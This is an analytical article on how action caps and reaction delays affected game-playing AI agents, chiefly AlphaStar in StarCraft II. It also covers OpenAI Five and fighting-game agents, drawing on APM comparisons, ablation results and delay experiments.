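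| Measurement (APM over five seconds, except the average) | AlphaStar | Human professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Average, game two | 180 | 270 (MaNa) |
| Highest peak, game two | 495, in combat | 615, switching hotkeys (MaNa) |
| Peaks outside combat | No figure given | Often 550–600 |
| Peaks in combat | Above 400 in 14 cases, six of them above 500 | Mostly 200–350 |
| Lowest combat peak in a winning game | Just under 500 | 215 |

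A few human combat peaks were much higher than 350 actions per minute (APM), but Korzekwa thought they were inflated because they often included repeated clicks and orders to train new units. He doubted that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM with fighting orders alone. Serral, a top player, reached 600 APM for ten seconds while tidying up after two battles, but about a third of those 100 actions came from holding down a key to produce units.

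Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar "seems to reserve a substantial portion of its limited actions budget" for the critical moment, when it can use those actions to destroy enemy forces. He has better evidence for his main conclusion, that AlphaStar had a large enough speed advantage to influence the matches, because peaks in combat are direct evidence of speed in combat. They don't show how AlphaStar behaved the rest of the time, for which Korzekwa gives only a graph of both players' APM through game two and their averages for that game. The last row of the table shows that AlphaStar never beat MaNa without reaching nearly 500 APM, but not that it needed that speed to win.

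Korzekwa lists five weaknesses in his method. His choice of players depended on a small number of Reddit users and some friends. He isn't an expert at the game, and he decided by eye what counted as combat. Scelight sometimes placed events a few seconds before or after they happened, which could move a peak into or out of a short fight. The five-second bins, which he took from the StarCraft community, were somewhat arbitrary. Scelight also left out some actions, including camera movements, and he had not checked its code for other omissions.

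These problems make the exact figures uncertain, but they probably don't explain the gap between AlphaStar's combat peaks and those of the professionals. The figures are harder to compare with numbers from other sources. Korzekwa's averages for game two are about a third below the overall averages DeepMind gave for AlphaStar and MaNa, so Scelight may count actions differently. We therefore can't tell from his peaks how close AlphaStar came to its cap of 600 APM over five seconds.

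### How AlphaStar set its pace

AlphaStar could save actions because it chose how long to wait after each one. It set the wait in game steps of about 45 milliseconds each. The 2019 version waited 370 milliseconds on average, or about eight steps, but Vinyals and colleagues report that a wait could last several seconds.

At that average, AlphaStar made 13 or 14 decisions in five seconds. By shortening its waits to five steps, it could make 22, the most it was allowed in that time. Under the looser limits of December 2018, it could use all 50 actions allowed in five seconds by acting about every two steps. AlphaStar could therefore go from idling to its maximum speed by changing one number, the length of its wait between decisions.

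David Silver said in the public Q&A after the 2018 matches that AlphaStar first learned these waits by copying human replays, which gave it a roughly human click rate. Reinforcement learning then lengthened or shortened them. In the 2019 version, reinforcement learning updated the wait separately from the rest of the action, so AlphaStar could learn a different pace while giving the same orders.

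AlphaStar could also use long waits to save money, as Silver explained in answer to a question. An agent that wants an expensive building can commit to several no-ops instead of spending on something cheaper. A quiet stretch in a replay may therefore mean that AlphaStar was short of minerals.

An agent with unlimited actions would also have reason to wait less between looks at the game during battle. Half a second without looking matters much more while an army is under fire than while workers are mining.

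Imitation of human players could also explain part of the low average, as DeepMind suggested. It could explain some of the bursts too, since people give more useful orders during battles than between them.

### How to tell saving from speeding up

Evidence that an agent saves actions would have to show that it acts less in quiet periods because of the cap. Suppose a minute of play has 50 quiet seconds followed by a ten-second battle, and an agent with no cap takes 150 actions in each part. A designer then caps it at 240 actions a minute.

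| Agent | Actions in 50 quiet seconds | Actions in 10 seconds of battle |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 150 (180 APM) | 150 (900 APM) |
| Cap of 240, no saving | 150 (180 APM) | 90 (540 APM) |
| Cap of 240, with saving | 100 (120 APM) | 140 (840 APM) |

All three agents act at least three times as fast in battle as before it, so watching one agent speed up isn't enough to tell whether it had been saving actions. The difference appears only in a comparison of their quiet periods. The agent that saves slows from 180 APM to 120 in the quiet period, while the one that doesn't save keeps its old pace and runs short of actions in the battle.

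Korzekwa had replays only of capped agents, and people differ from AlphaStar in too many ways to stand in for an uncapped version. MaNa's 270 APM in game two, for example, included a lot of hotkey switching. In a quick experiment, Korzekwa played one game against the computer with deliberate extra clicking and compared it with an ordinary game from earlier that day. His average rose from 50 APM to 130, and he thought the two games went about equally well. A human average can more than double for reasons that have little to do with the game, so a lower figure for AlphaStar is weak evidence that it was holding back.

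The longest window in the December 2018 limits was one minute, so saving actions could only help if it happened in the last minute before a fight. An average over the whole game can't show whether it did.

DeepMind released the replays of these matches, so a partial test is possible. An analyst could compare AlphaStar's action rate in the minute before each large battle with its rate in other quiet minutes. If it was saving actions, it should have slowed down before the battles it could anticipate. A slowdown could have other causes, since a marching army needs few orders, but the 2019 ladder games would help check for these. The cap in those games counted only actions from the previous five seconds, so AlphaStar gained nothing by slowing down earlier than that. If both versions slowed down well before battles, that would suggest a cause other than the cap.

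The two versions also differed in their camera rules and training, so even this comparison would not settle the question. A better comparison would use agents that differ only in their caps. Vinyals and colleagues trained such agents, including one with no cap, and published their playing strength but not the timing of their actions.

### Fast thinking as another explanation

The former semi-professional player who argued that StarCraft tests fast, exact choice explained AlphaStar's bursts differently. He argued that MaNa's hotkey switching shows human hands can move at these speeds. In his view, players act more slowly in battle because they have to work out what to do. Years of practice shorten that time, until a professional can recognise a familiar situation and know the right move within milliseconds. He compared AlphaStar to a chess program in a speed game, which beats a person by finding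 better moves faster, not by moving the pieces faster.

His argument would explain why people and AlphaStar acted fastest at different times. Battles are hard to think through, so people slow down in them and click fastest when little is at stake. AlphaStar's network took about 50 milliseconds to compute an action, and a network of this kind does roughly as much computation for a simple position as for a complicated one. So AlphaStar could keep up its pace in a battle without having saved actions beforehand.

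His claim about human hands is less convincing. MaNa was alternating between two keys, while many of AlphaStar's orders in battle each required a separate choice of units and target. A pianist can repeat one note much faster than they can play a random series of notes. Human players in battle are probably limited by both thinking time and dexterity. Either limit would keep their peak action rates in combat low, which is another reason not to treat the gap between them and AlphaStar as evidence that AlphaStar was saving actions.

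### The ladder version

The version of AlphaStar that played on the public ladder may have shown the opposite pattern. By September 2019, players had shared dozens of replays of opponents they believed to be AlphaStar. One clue was that these opponents never assigned units to number keys, which, as far as Korzekwa knew, strong human players always do. He looked at some of the replays, in less detail than the games against MaNa, and found that the opponents peaked at no more than 380 APM and that these peaks came outside combat.

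This fits the theory, since a five-second window gives an agent almost no reason to save actions for a later battle. But the way the game counts actions could produce the same pattern. Repeated orders raised APM without using up AlphaStar's allowance, while camera movements used up the allowance without raising APM. So AlphaStar could have reached its cap in a battle spread over several screens and still shown a lower APM than during a burst of production.

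The figure of 380 APM is also far below the final version's published peaks, the lowest of which was 621, but the figures may still be compatible. As Protoss, AlphaStar exceeded 537 APM only 0.1% of the time, or about 0.6 seconds in a ten-minute game, so a small sample of replays could easily miss its fastest moments. Some of the replays may also have come from the less trained versions that DeepMind tested on the ladder, or from human players with odd habits. Vinyals and colleagues don't say whether the published peaks occurred in battle.

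### OpenAI Five and scarce abilities

OpenAI Five is a useful comparison because it had to choose between acting now and waiting, though that choice came from Dota 2's rules rather than from the limit on its actions. Many abilities in the game have a cooldown, a period after each use in which the hero can't use the ability again. Using a powerful ability in a minor fight may therefore leave it unavailable for a major one. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five used long-cooldown abilities and resources more readily than human players, who tended to save both in case a better opportunity came along.

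This is only an impression. Berner and colleagues describe the agent's style in broad terms, drawing on comments from human players, and warn that it is hard to analyse rigorously. They don't report how often either side used an ability or how good the opportunities were.

Some of the difference may come from how OpenAI set up the game. Until a certain time in the game, a script bought a replacement whenever the agent used up a consumable item, such as one that heals a hero. The agent therefore had little reason to hoard these items early on. Abilities, which are limited by cooldowns, had no such script, so this explanation does not apply to them.

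OpenAI Five's training rewards may have encouraged it to use abilities early. It received small rewards during the game for events such as gaining gold or damaging buildings, and the training system multiplied them by a factor that shrank throughout the game, reaching 60% of its starting value after ten minutes. A reward two minutes later therefore counted about 10% less. The agent also discounted all future rewards, over a horizon that had grown to 840 seconds by the end of training. At that horizon, a two-minute delay reduced a reward's value by about another 13%. Together, these effects made a small reward worth about 22% less if it came two minutes later.

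That is enough to change some decisions. Suppose an ability takes two minutes to recharge, using it now would earn a reward of 4, and a chance to earn 10 may come up just before it recharges. Without any discounting, the agent should save the ability if the probability of that chance is above 40%, and the 22% reduction raises this threshold to 51%. The real effect is harder to estimate, because OpenAI introduced the shrinking factor to offset the larger rewards that heroes earn late in the game and did not apply it to the reward for winning.

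People may also wait too long. OpenAI Five beat the world champions and won 99.4% of its public games, so its readiness to use abilities can't have been a serious handicap. An agent that has learned how often good opportunities arise may have less reason to wait than a player who worries about missing the best one. Berner and colleagues also noticed that the agent was good at judging when to risk attacking with a badly hurt hero, where people are often cautious. It may have chosen its moments well even though it saved its abilities less than people do.

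## How much playing strength did the limits cost?

DeepMind's agents played about as well at half of AlphaStar's standard action cap as at the full cap, but much worse at a tenth of it. Agents with twice the cap, or with no cap, were also weaker. These results come from an ablation that Vinyals and colleagues published with the 2019 version of AlphaStar, and they are the most direct evidence of how much a cap reduces playing strength.

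### Seven caps compared

DeepMind trained a separate agent under each of seven caps, using a simplified version of AlphaStar's training. Every agent played Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction. Training stopped after 10 billion steps, which would take a little over two days at the speed of DeepMind's full system. The final AlphaStar trained for 44 days. Each agent played half its training games against its current self and the other half against earlier versions, mostly the ones that were hardest for it to beat. The experiment left out exploiters, which the full training used to find weaknesses in the main agents.

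DeepMind then rated each agent over 11,000 games against a fixed set of Protoss opponents. These included 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies, such as an early switch to flying units, and 40 early agents from the full training run. The ratings use an Elo scale, on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. An opponent that never acts has a rating of zero.

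| Cap, as a share of the standard | Non-duplicate actions per 5 s | Rating | Expected win rate of the standard-cap agent | The same, by the normal-curve formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 98% | 100% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 | 73% | 84% |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 58% | 62% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | – | – |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 58% | 63% |
| No cap | No limit | 1,392 | 59% | 64% |

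The action counts assume that DeepMind kept the five-second window and changed only the allowance. The first column of win rates follows from the formula that Vinyals and colleagues give for their ratings:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/400)),

where d is the standard-cap agent's rating minus the other agent's. Chess ratings use 10 in place of e, so a gap of 395 points, which means a 73% win rate here, would mean 91% in chess. Vinyals and colleagues also give an approximation based on the normal curve, Φ(d/400), but it doesn't match the main formula closely. It makes the larger gaps look more serious, as the last column shows, without changing the order of the agents.

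Both columns are predictions, because the agents' ratings come from games against the fixed opponents, not against one another. A direct match could turn out differently, because StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million such circles among the agents from the full training run.

### How to read the ratings

Vinyals and colleagues write that reducing APM "substantially reduces performance". This fits the agents with a tenth or a quarter of the cap, but the agent with half the cap lost only four rating points, which is too few to count as a measurable loss. In 11,000 games between equal players, chance alone typically moves the result by about half a percentage point, or eight rating points.

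The larger gaps are too big to come from luck in the games used to rate the agents, but luck in training could explain part of them. Two agents trained the same way can differ in strength, and the published chart gives only one rating for each cap, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single rating.

Playing strength fell faster as the cap tightened. It fell by 4 points when the cap dropped from 22 actions per five seconds to 11, by another 117 from 11 to 5.5, and by 274 more from 5.5 to 2.2. We would expect this if a few actions are worth far more than the rest and a limited agent gives up the least valuable ones first.

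But the ratings don't show that the agents did this. The final AlphaStar made about 160 decisions a minute on average, while half the cap allows 132 non-duplicate actions a minute. If the agents in the ablation had a similar pace, the agent with half the cap may have dropped its least useful actions or given each order to more units. Or many of those decisions may have been repeated orders or no-ops that didn't count toward the cap, so halving it may have barely restricted the agent.

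Even the agent with a tenth of the cap had a rating of 1,145, well above the game's built-in Elite opponent (603) and above an AlphaStar trained only to imitate people (936). By the main formula, it would beat the imitation-trained agent 63% of the time. It had only about 26 non-duplicate actions a minute, though a single action could direct its whole army.

Other training choices affected playing strength as much as the cap did. When DeepMind kept the standard cap but trained an agent against an even mixture of all its past versions, the agent's rating was 1,143, almost the same as that of an agent allowed only a tenth of the standard cap. Adding exploiters to the standard setup raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

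### Why looser caps also hurt

An agent can leave spare actions unused, so the lower ratings of the agents with a doubled cap or no cap must come from how they learned or how DeepMind tested them.

Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have focused more on refining their control of individual units than on learning a variety of strategies, but they report no measurements of either.

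The mechanism is plausible. As DeepMind explains, some strategies are easier to improve than others, and an agent that learns only from its results will concentrate on those. It never gets good at the others, so they seem worse than they are, and it eventually abandons them. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to control ground units well. Its first attempts with flying units will be clumsy and lose games, even if flying units could work better in the long run. With a loose cap, fine control wins more battles, so the agent has even less reason to try something else.

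If this explanation is right, the simplified training probably made the problem worse. The ablation had no exploiters, which make it harder for an agent to win with a single strategy. Its agents also had about a twentieth of the full training, so practicing fine control left less time to learn everything else. With exploiters and 44 days of training, a loose cap might have done less harm, or even helped.

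The choice of opponents may also have contributed. Each agent trained against versions of itself, presumably under its own cap, so the uncapped agent learned to beat uncapped opponents. DeepMind then tested it against agents that had probably trained under the standard cap. It may have learned to guard against rapid attacks that these opponents didn't make, while the standard-cap agent faced opponents at the pace it was used to. The same mismatch could exaggerate how much a tight cap weakened play, since the slowest agents would not have trained against opponents as fast as those in the test.

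It isn't clear how fast the uncapped agent played. AlphaStar's training penalised departures from human play, which would have discouraged the agent from acting thousands of times a minute. The uncapped agent's replays could help to decide between the explanations. If the agent neglected strategy, it should have built a narrower range of units than the standard-cap agent and lost mostly to unusual strategies. If the opponents' pace was the problem, its rating should recover against uncapped opponents.

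### Stalkers and the pull of fine control

AlphaStar's wins over professionals in December 2018, under the looser of its two caps, are some evidence that speed leads an agent to rely on fine control. In the AI Impacts comparison, Korzekwa notes that AlphaStar tended to build armies of flying units and Stalkers, which walk and shoot from a distance. Stalkers can learn to Blink, or teleport a short way. A fast enough player can Blink each damaged Stalker out of a fight just before it dies, so the army lasts longer. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a news report on a StarCraft site, compared the precision of AlphaStar's Blinks to that of bots with inhumanly high APM.

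MaNa had a similar impression and attributed AlphaStar's victories more to mechanics than to decisions. In the public Q&A after the matches, he called unit control the best part of its play and said that it had won whenever the two armies were about the same size. He thought its worst fault was that it tended not to develop more advanced units.

The preference for Stalkers is still weak evidence about the cap because, as DeepMind explained, some agents had goals besides winning, such as building more of a particular unit. One agent in the matches built many Disruptors, and Vinyals said in the Q&A that an agent that "liked" Disruptors received extra reward for building them. The agents that favoured Stalkers may have had a similar incentive. A better comparison would use agents with the same goals and different caps.

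Unlike MaNa, DeepMind attributed the victories to better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions. It cited AlphaStar's low average APM and a new version with a camera that was almost as strong on DeepMind's internal ratings. Neither fact rules out an advantage from speed in battle, and the camera version tested what AlphaStar could see.

In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019) suspected that if DeepMind tightened the cap, AlphaStar's existing strategies would falter, but that with enough training it would find others that worked. The ablation supports the second half of this prediction, at least down to half the standard cap, because the agent trained under that limit was as strong as the one with the full allowance. It is unknown whether that agent used different strategies, since Vinyals and colleagues published the agents' ratings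 but not what the agents built.

The ladder version of AlphaStar played repetitively despite its tighter cap. In *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, Liu (2021) examined 90 of its replays and found that in 93.3% of its games as Zerg, it first built a second base and then attacked with units called Ravagers. As Protoss, it mostly harassed its opponents with the same two kinds of unit. In one game, it spent minutes marching back and forth in front of invisible enemies without building a unit that could detect them, although it had everything it needed to build one.

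Liu concludes that many of AlphaStar's wins came from small advantages in unit control, and that it chose risky attacks and defences because its control was so precise. The cap limited how often AlphaStar could act, but not how accurately. Liu also calculates that AlphaStar's Protoss agent made effective actions at a rate 58% higher than its opponents' once camera movements are left out. That figure is too high, because the game's count of effective actions already excludes camera movements. The published averages are 182 effective actions per minute for the agent and 154 for its opponents, a difference of 18%.

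The repetition may have had little to do with the cap. Liu attributes it to the training method, which rewards an agent for finding the single best answer to a mixture of opponents. Liu nevertheless suggests that caps of 150 or 120 EPM might lead agents to learn better strategies. In the ablation, no agent with a cap below the standard had a higher rating, which counts against this. But a rating reflects both strategy and control, so weaker control could have offset a better strategy.

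### A cap imposed after training

Vinyals and colleagues also tested how a cap affects an agent that can't adapt to it. They had the version of AlphaStar trained only to imitate people play against itself under caps from zero to twice the standard. Two identical agents should each win half their games, so a win rate below half for the capped copy would show how much the cap weakened it. They report that the standard cap did not affect its performance.

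The likely reason is that the standard cap rarely restricted the agent. It had learned from ordinary players, who seldom take more than 22 different actions in five seconds, so it could stay under the limit without using its actions any better.

Under a much tighter cap, though, the monitoring layer would discard many of the agent's orders, perhaps including half the orders in a retreat. An agent that trains under such a cap loses games when this happens and can learn to avoid it, for example by starting the retreat earlier.

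We would therefore expect a tight cap to weaken an agent less if the agent has trained under it. The two experiments can't confirm this, because they used agents with different training and measured strength in different ways. A direct test would take the agent trained under the standard cap, impose a quarter of that cap on it, and rate it against the same fixed opponents. If its rating fell below 1,419, the difference would estimate how much training under the tighter cap had helped, though it would also include any effect of the different training opponents.

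### From ten straight wins to the ladder

AlphaStar's results against people can't show how much playing strength it lost to the tighter cap, because DeepMind changed too much else between the two versions. The earlier version beat TLO and MaNa 10–0 in December 2018. The final version won 61 of its 90 games on the public ladder in 2019 and ranked above 99.8% of roughly 90,000 active players on the European server.

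| | December 2018 | Final version on the ladder, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | Whole map, apart from what the game hides | Camera-like view |
| Factions | Protoss against Protoss | Each of the three, against all three |
| Maps | One | Four |
| Opponents | Two professionals, one of them not playing his usual faction | Players chosen by the ladder's matchmaking system |
| What opponents knew | That they were playing an AI | Not told that they were playing an AI |
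| Agents | Several, with different strategies | One for each faction |
| Training | 14 days | 44 days, in a new league |

The drop in AlphaStar's win rate from 100% to 68% is weak evidence of the cap's effect on its playing strength. The ladder tries to match players of similar strength, so a player who keeps winning meets stronger opponents. In Protoss against Protoss games, the only pairing both versions played, AlphaStar won 11 of 14 on the ladder.

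Ratings allow a slightly better comparison. On the ladder, AlphaStar was rated 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating method by applying it to 200 of TLO's recent games, which gave him a rating of 6,334. Their formula for ladder ratings, Φ(d/568), where d is the difference in ratings, implies that AlphaStar's Protoss agent would win about 46% of its games against him. Before DeepMind published its figures, Korzekwa had already judged from replays and players' reports that the ladder version would not be the favourite in a rematch.

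That may be a smaller step down from 5–0 than it seems, because TLO played his 2018 games with a faction he doesn't normally play. DeepMind estimated a rating close to 7,000 for the agents that beat MaNa, also well above the ladder ratings, but that estimate came from an internal leaderboard rather than the public ladder. The 2018 agents might have earned a much lower rating on the public ladder, especially after opponents learned their habits.

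At least one of the other changes, the camera, also reduced playing strength. In a separate ablation, the imitation-trained AlphaStar won 96% of games against the built-in Elite opponent without a camera and 87% with one. An early camera version lost a live game to MaNa in January 2019, after only seven days of training. It moved its army back and forth across the map while MaNa harassed its base, a mistake that more actions would not necessarily have prevented.

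## What did reaction delays change?

Reaction delays took away reflexes that some agents depended on, but how much weaker the agents became varied by game. OpenAI more than doubled OpenAI Five's reaction delay and saw no change in its play. Agents in fighting games became much weaker, but recovered some of their strength when they could predict what was about to happen.

A reaction delay makes an agent act on out-of-date information but, unlike an action cap, doesn't limit how often it acts. With a half-second delay, each decision is based on what the game looked like half a second earlier. The agent can carry out a planned attack as fast as before, but it can't dodge a blow that lands less than half a second after it becomes visible.

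### Which reflexes a delay removes

Whether an agent with delayed reactions can respond to a move depends on the move's timing. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) trained agents in Footsies, a simple fighting game that runs at 60 frames a second. Each attack has a startup period during which the opponent can see it coming and block. This period lasts 11 frames, or 183 milliseconds (ms), for the slowest attack and 2 to 4 frames for the other three.

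An agent with a delay of 12 frames (200 ms) therefore can't block any of these attacks on sight. It has to guess when one is coming or stay out of range. It can still punish a special attack that misses, because the attacker then stays vulnerable for another 29 or 47 frames.

McDonald and colleagues trained agents with no reaction delay and with a 12-frame delay, five times each. The undelayed agents won more often than the delayed ones against an opponent that pressed buttons at random, but failed against one that stood still. The delayed agents won nearly every game against the motionless opponent. This is probably because an agent with perfect reactions can do well by waiting for the other player to attack, so it never learns to start a fight.

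This is the most direct evidence that a delay can make an agent take the initiative, though random and motionless opponents are a poor test of skill. Delay doesn't always have this effect, since other agents in the study, trained with a delay of 8 frames, attacked the motionless opponent less as they improved. At much longer delays, McDonald and colleagues saw play become almost random, because the agents could do little but guess.

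### Small effects in team games

OpenAI raised OpenAI Five's reaction time from 80 to 200 ms before a public match in August 2018. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that gameplay changed, and that the agent's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes.

That is plausible for Dota 2, but OpenAI observed it without isolating the effect of the delay. In the same announcement, OpenAI expanded the choice of heroes to 18 and added parts of the game the agent had previously played without. Training also continued, so improvement elsewhere could have hidden a small loss from the delay. The agent then won two of three games against a team of commentators and former professionals, losing the one in which the audience chose the agent's heroes.

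The final version of OpenAI Five reacted to events in 167 to 267 ms. According to Berner and colleagues, the agent received an observation every four frames and computed its response while the game ran for four more. Its reaction to an event therefore took five to eight frames, depending on when the event happened between observations. If all four delays are equally likely, the average is 6.5 frames, or 217 ms.

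OpenAI also let the agent choose the exact frame for each action within the four-frame interval. The agent never learned to use this option well, and acting at the start of the interval worked better. More precise timing either had little value or was too hard to learn.

DeepMind's agents for Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena, had a clearer speed advantage over people. In this mode, two teams try to steal each other's flags, and a player can tag opponents to send them back to their base. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) reports that the agents took an average of 258 ms to try to tag an opponent who had just come into view, while people took an average of 559 ms.

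To test how much this mattered, DeepMind interfered with the agents' ability to fire, without retraining them, and had them play against the game's scripted bots. The agents won as often as before until their average time to a successful tag exceeded 375 ms. At 448 ms, their win rate fell to 85%.

These figures are average tagging times, not delays that DeepMind added to every action. The agents could still move and turn as quickly as before, which matters a lot for avoiding opponents and carrying flags. Even at 448 ms, they tagged faster than people, who averaged 627 ms for successful tags. The test therefore suggests that the agents could lose some speed and still do well against bots, but not that they would have beaten people if they had reacted at human speed.

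### Prediction as a substitute for reflexes

Delays hurt performance much more in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game where players try to knock each other off a platform. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained an agent with a 33 ms reaction time that outscored ten ranked professionals. They then trained delayed versions, which received the recent frames and their own recent actions as input. Agents with delays of 2 or 4 frames were still fairly strong, but performance fell sharply at around 6 to 10 frames. At the game's 60 frames a second, that is 100 to 167 ms, or twice as long if the paper counts only the frames on which the agent acted, which were every second frame.

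The three researchers suspected that slower reactions were only part of the problem. A delay also puts more time between an action and its reward, so the agent has more trouble learning which actions worked.

In their 2018 follow-up, Firoiu and colleagues first checked whether reaction delays caused difficulty only in Smash Bros. by training agents on six Atari games with delays from 0 to 333 ms. Longer delays lowered scores in five of the games and had mixed results in Ms. Pacman. In Smash Bros., agents with longer delays also learned more slowly and scored lower against the game's built-in opponent.

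This happens because a delayed agent doesn't know what state the game will be in when its action takes effect. By the time a punch comes out, its character may be in the air or stunned. In principle, the agent could work this out from the latest observation and the actions it has sent that the game hasn't yet carried out. But the number of possible sequences of waiting actions grows very quickly with the delay. With the 54 controller inputs that the 2017 agents used, seven waiting actions have 54⁷ possible sequences, or about 1.3 trillion.

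Firoiu and colleagues' solution was a second neural network that predicts the next state of the game. Suppose d actions are waiting, from a₀ (the oldest) to a_(d−1). The network P starts from the latest observed state, s₀, and works through the list one action at a time:

sᵢ₊₁ = P(sᵢ, aᵢ).

After d rounds, the agent has an estimate of the state in which its next action will take effect, and it chooses the action for that state instead of the outdated one. People seem to do something similar when they return a tennis serve, moving to where they expect the ball to be.

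When agents with a four-step delay played one another, those that predicted all four steps clearly outscored those that predicted two or none. Against the game's built-in opponent, agents that used prediction did slightly worse, probably because that opponent is easy to exploit and the extra network for prediction slowed training.

The agents also played Professor Pro, then the top player in the UK and ranked 41st in the world. Without prediction, an agent with a delay of about 200 ms lost all six games. With prediction, an agent with the same delay won three and lost five, and one with a delay of about 233 ms won two and lost five. These samples are small. Even if prediction made no difference at 200 ms, all three wins would go to the agent with prediction about 15% of the time by chance. The games between agents are better evidence that prediction helped.

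Prediction can't fully replace reflexes, because the other player may do something unexpected. The 2018 network treated the opponent as part of the environment and didn't model their choices separately. Running the network also took time, and at a delay of 18 frames (300 ms), the agent needed so many rounds of prediction that it could no longer keep up with the game.

### Stronger agents with longer delays

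Later Smash Bros. agents play well with even longer delays. *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*, by Firoiu (writing as vladfi1), describes a successor that first learns from recordings of human games, which makes it play much more like a person. Human habits already suit a player who reacts slowly, so imitation may help an agent cope with a delay, although the page includes no test of this.

In *Faynt*, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) tested two of their own undelayed agents against 14 versions of Slippi-AI with delays of 21 or 24 frames (350 or 400 ms). The two agents also played undelayed opponents, including seven from Firoiu's original project. The table covers games in which both sides used a character that the opposing agent had trained to play.

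| Opponent | Opponent's delay | Wins by the larger Faynt agent | Wins by the smaller Faynt agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 versions of Slippi-AI | 350 or 400 ms | 149 of 244 (61%) | 240 of 244 (98%) |
| One unreleased version of Slippi-AI | None | 58 of 68 (85%) | 68 of 68 (100%) |
| Seven agents from the original project | None | 234 of 238 (98%) | 238 of 238 (100%) |

The larger Faynt agent had the most trouble with the delayed opponents. Against one specialist with a 350 ms delay, it won only 2 of 12 games. A delay of that length doesn't prevent strong play, even in a very fast game.

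The opponents differed in training as well as reaction time, so the results don't show that the delay was harmless. Janati and colleagues say they haven't isolated its effect. The closest comparison is between two versions of a specialist based on the same human player, one with a 350 ms delay and one with a 400 ms delay. When the larger Faynt agent used characters other than the specialist's, it won 7 of 50 games against the faster version and 17 of 50 against the slower one. The smaller agent won 35 against the faster version and 43 against the slower one. The extra 50 ms may have weakened the specialist, but the two versions may also have differed in other ways.

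### Pressure without fast reflexes

A delayed agent can also beat people by attacking constantly. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) built agents for one-on-one duels in the online game Blade & Soul. They delayed the agents' reactions by an average of 230 ms, which matched the average reaction time of the game's professional players.

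Oh and colleagues trained agents with three fighting styles by changing the rewards. The aggressive agent lost more reward the longer a fight lasted and the farther it stayed from its opponent. The defensive agent had neither penalty, and its rewards gave more weight to preserving its own health.

| Style | Average length of a fight | Win rate against a basic agent | Record against professionals |
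|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 67 seconds | 59.5% | 11 wins, 1 loss |
| Balanced | 92 seconds | 63.8% | 5 wins, 7 losses |
| Defensive | 180 seconds | 63.2% | 5 wins, 5 losses |

The aggressive agent had the best record against people but the worst against the basic agent, which had trained without any of these styles, so its advantage seems to depend on having human opponents. Interviews with the professionals suggest that it won by not allowing the breaks people often need between exchanges. Giving it a human reaction time didn't reduce its ability to play without breaks.

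The professionals played only 10 or 12 games against each style, and there was no undelayed agent for comparison. The records show that an agent can win with a human-length reaction delay, but not how much the delay weakened its play.

Oh and colleagues also found an advantage in reacting less often. The agents chose skills every tenth of a second, but performed best when they kept moving in the same direction for a full second. Holding a direction for less time would have let them change course sooner, but made it harder to learn any purposeful movement.

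### AlphaStar's two delays

AlphaStar's delays were harder to interpret because it controlled one of them. It chose how long to wait before its next look at the game, and this wait averaged 370 ms. Processing an observation and carrying out an action took about 110 ms, according to Vinyals and colleagues.

AlphaStar would usually have reacted in less than 480 ms, the sum of the 370 ms wait between looks and the 110 ms delay. If every wait lasted 370 ms, an unexpected event would come halfway through one on average. AlphaStar would then notice it after 185 ms and respond about 295 ms after the event. If the event came just before the next look, the response would take only about 110 ms. Firoiu and colleagues give 250 ms as the average human visual reaction time.

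The average wait can also hide faster reactions at the moments that matter most. Suppose AlphaStar looks at the game every 200 ms during two crucial seconds, then every 750 ms for the next three. It waits 14 times in five seconds, for an average of 357 ms, which is close to the published figure. But its average reaction time is about 210 ms in the crucial seconds and 485 ms in the other three.

AlphaStar could also time a look for when it expected the enemy to arrive. We would need to know how long it waited during battles to tell how fast it reacted. OpenAI Five's delay is easier to judge because it stayed within the same range throughout the game.

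### A delay instead of a cap

In the online discussion of AI Impacts' comparison, one reader proposed replacing AlphaStar's action caps with a single delay of 400 to 500 ms, to make its play more interesting rather than to copy human limits exactly. The reader argued that very fast, accurate clicking would then be of little use and AlphaStar would have to plan further ahead. DeepMind would also have only one number to set, instead of separate limits on speed, accuracy and the camera.

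A fixed delay would have been a useful addition to the cap but a poor replacement for it. Its main advantage is that it would apply to every reaction, even in decisive moments, so AlphaStar could no longer react faster by shortening its waits. The Footsies results also suggest that a delay can push an agent away from purely reactive play. Judging by the Slippi-AI agents, a 400 ms delay probably wouldn't be crippling, especially as StarCraft II depends less on split-second reactions than Smash Bros. does.

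The proposal is less convincing about fast clicking. AlphaStar regularly used Blink to teleport damaged Stalkers out of battle. If concentrated fire killed a Stalker in one second, a 450 ms delay would mean AlphaStar had to order the escape based on what it saw when the Stalker still had 45% of its health. If the enemy kept firing at the same target, AlphaStar could predict this and the Stalker would still escape just in time. If the enemy changed targets, AlphaStar would withdraw the wrong Stalker and notice the new target 450 ms late. The delay would make the tactic less reliable, but AlphaStar could still use it.

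A delay also doesn't limit how many things an agent can do at once. A person who needs half a second for each decision can make only two a second, but a delayed agent can start a new decision before the previous one takes effect. It could still direct dozens of units in different parts of the map, arrange its army before a battle, attack several bases at once and keep up the pressure for the whole game. None of this requires quick reactions, and the aggressive Blade & Soul agent showed how effective constant pressure can be against people.

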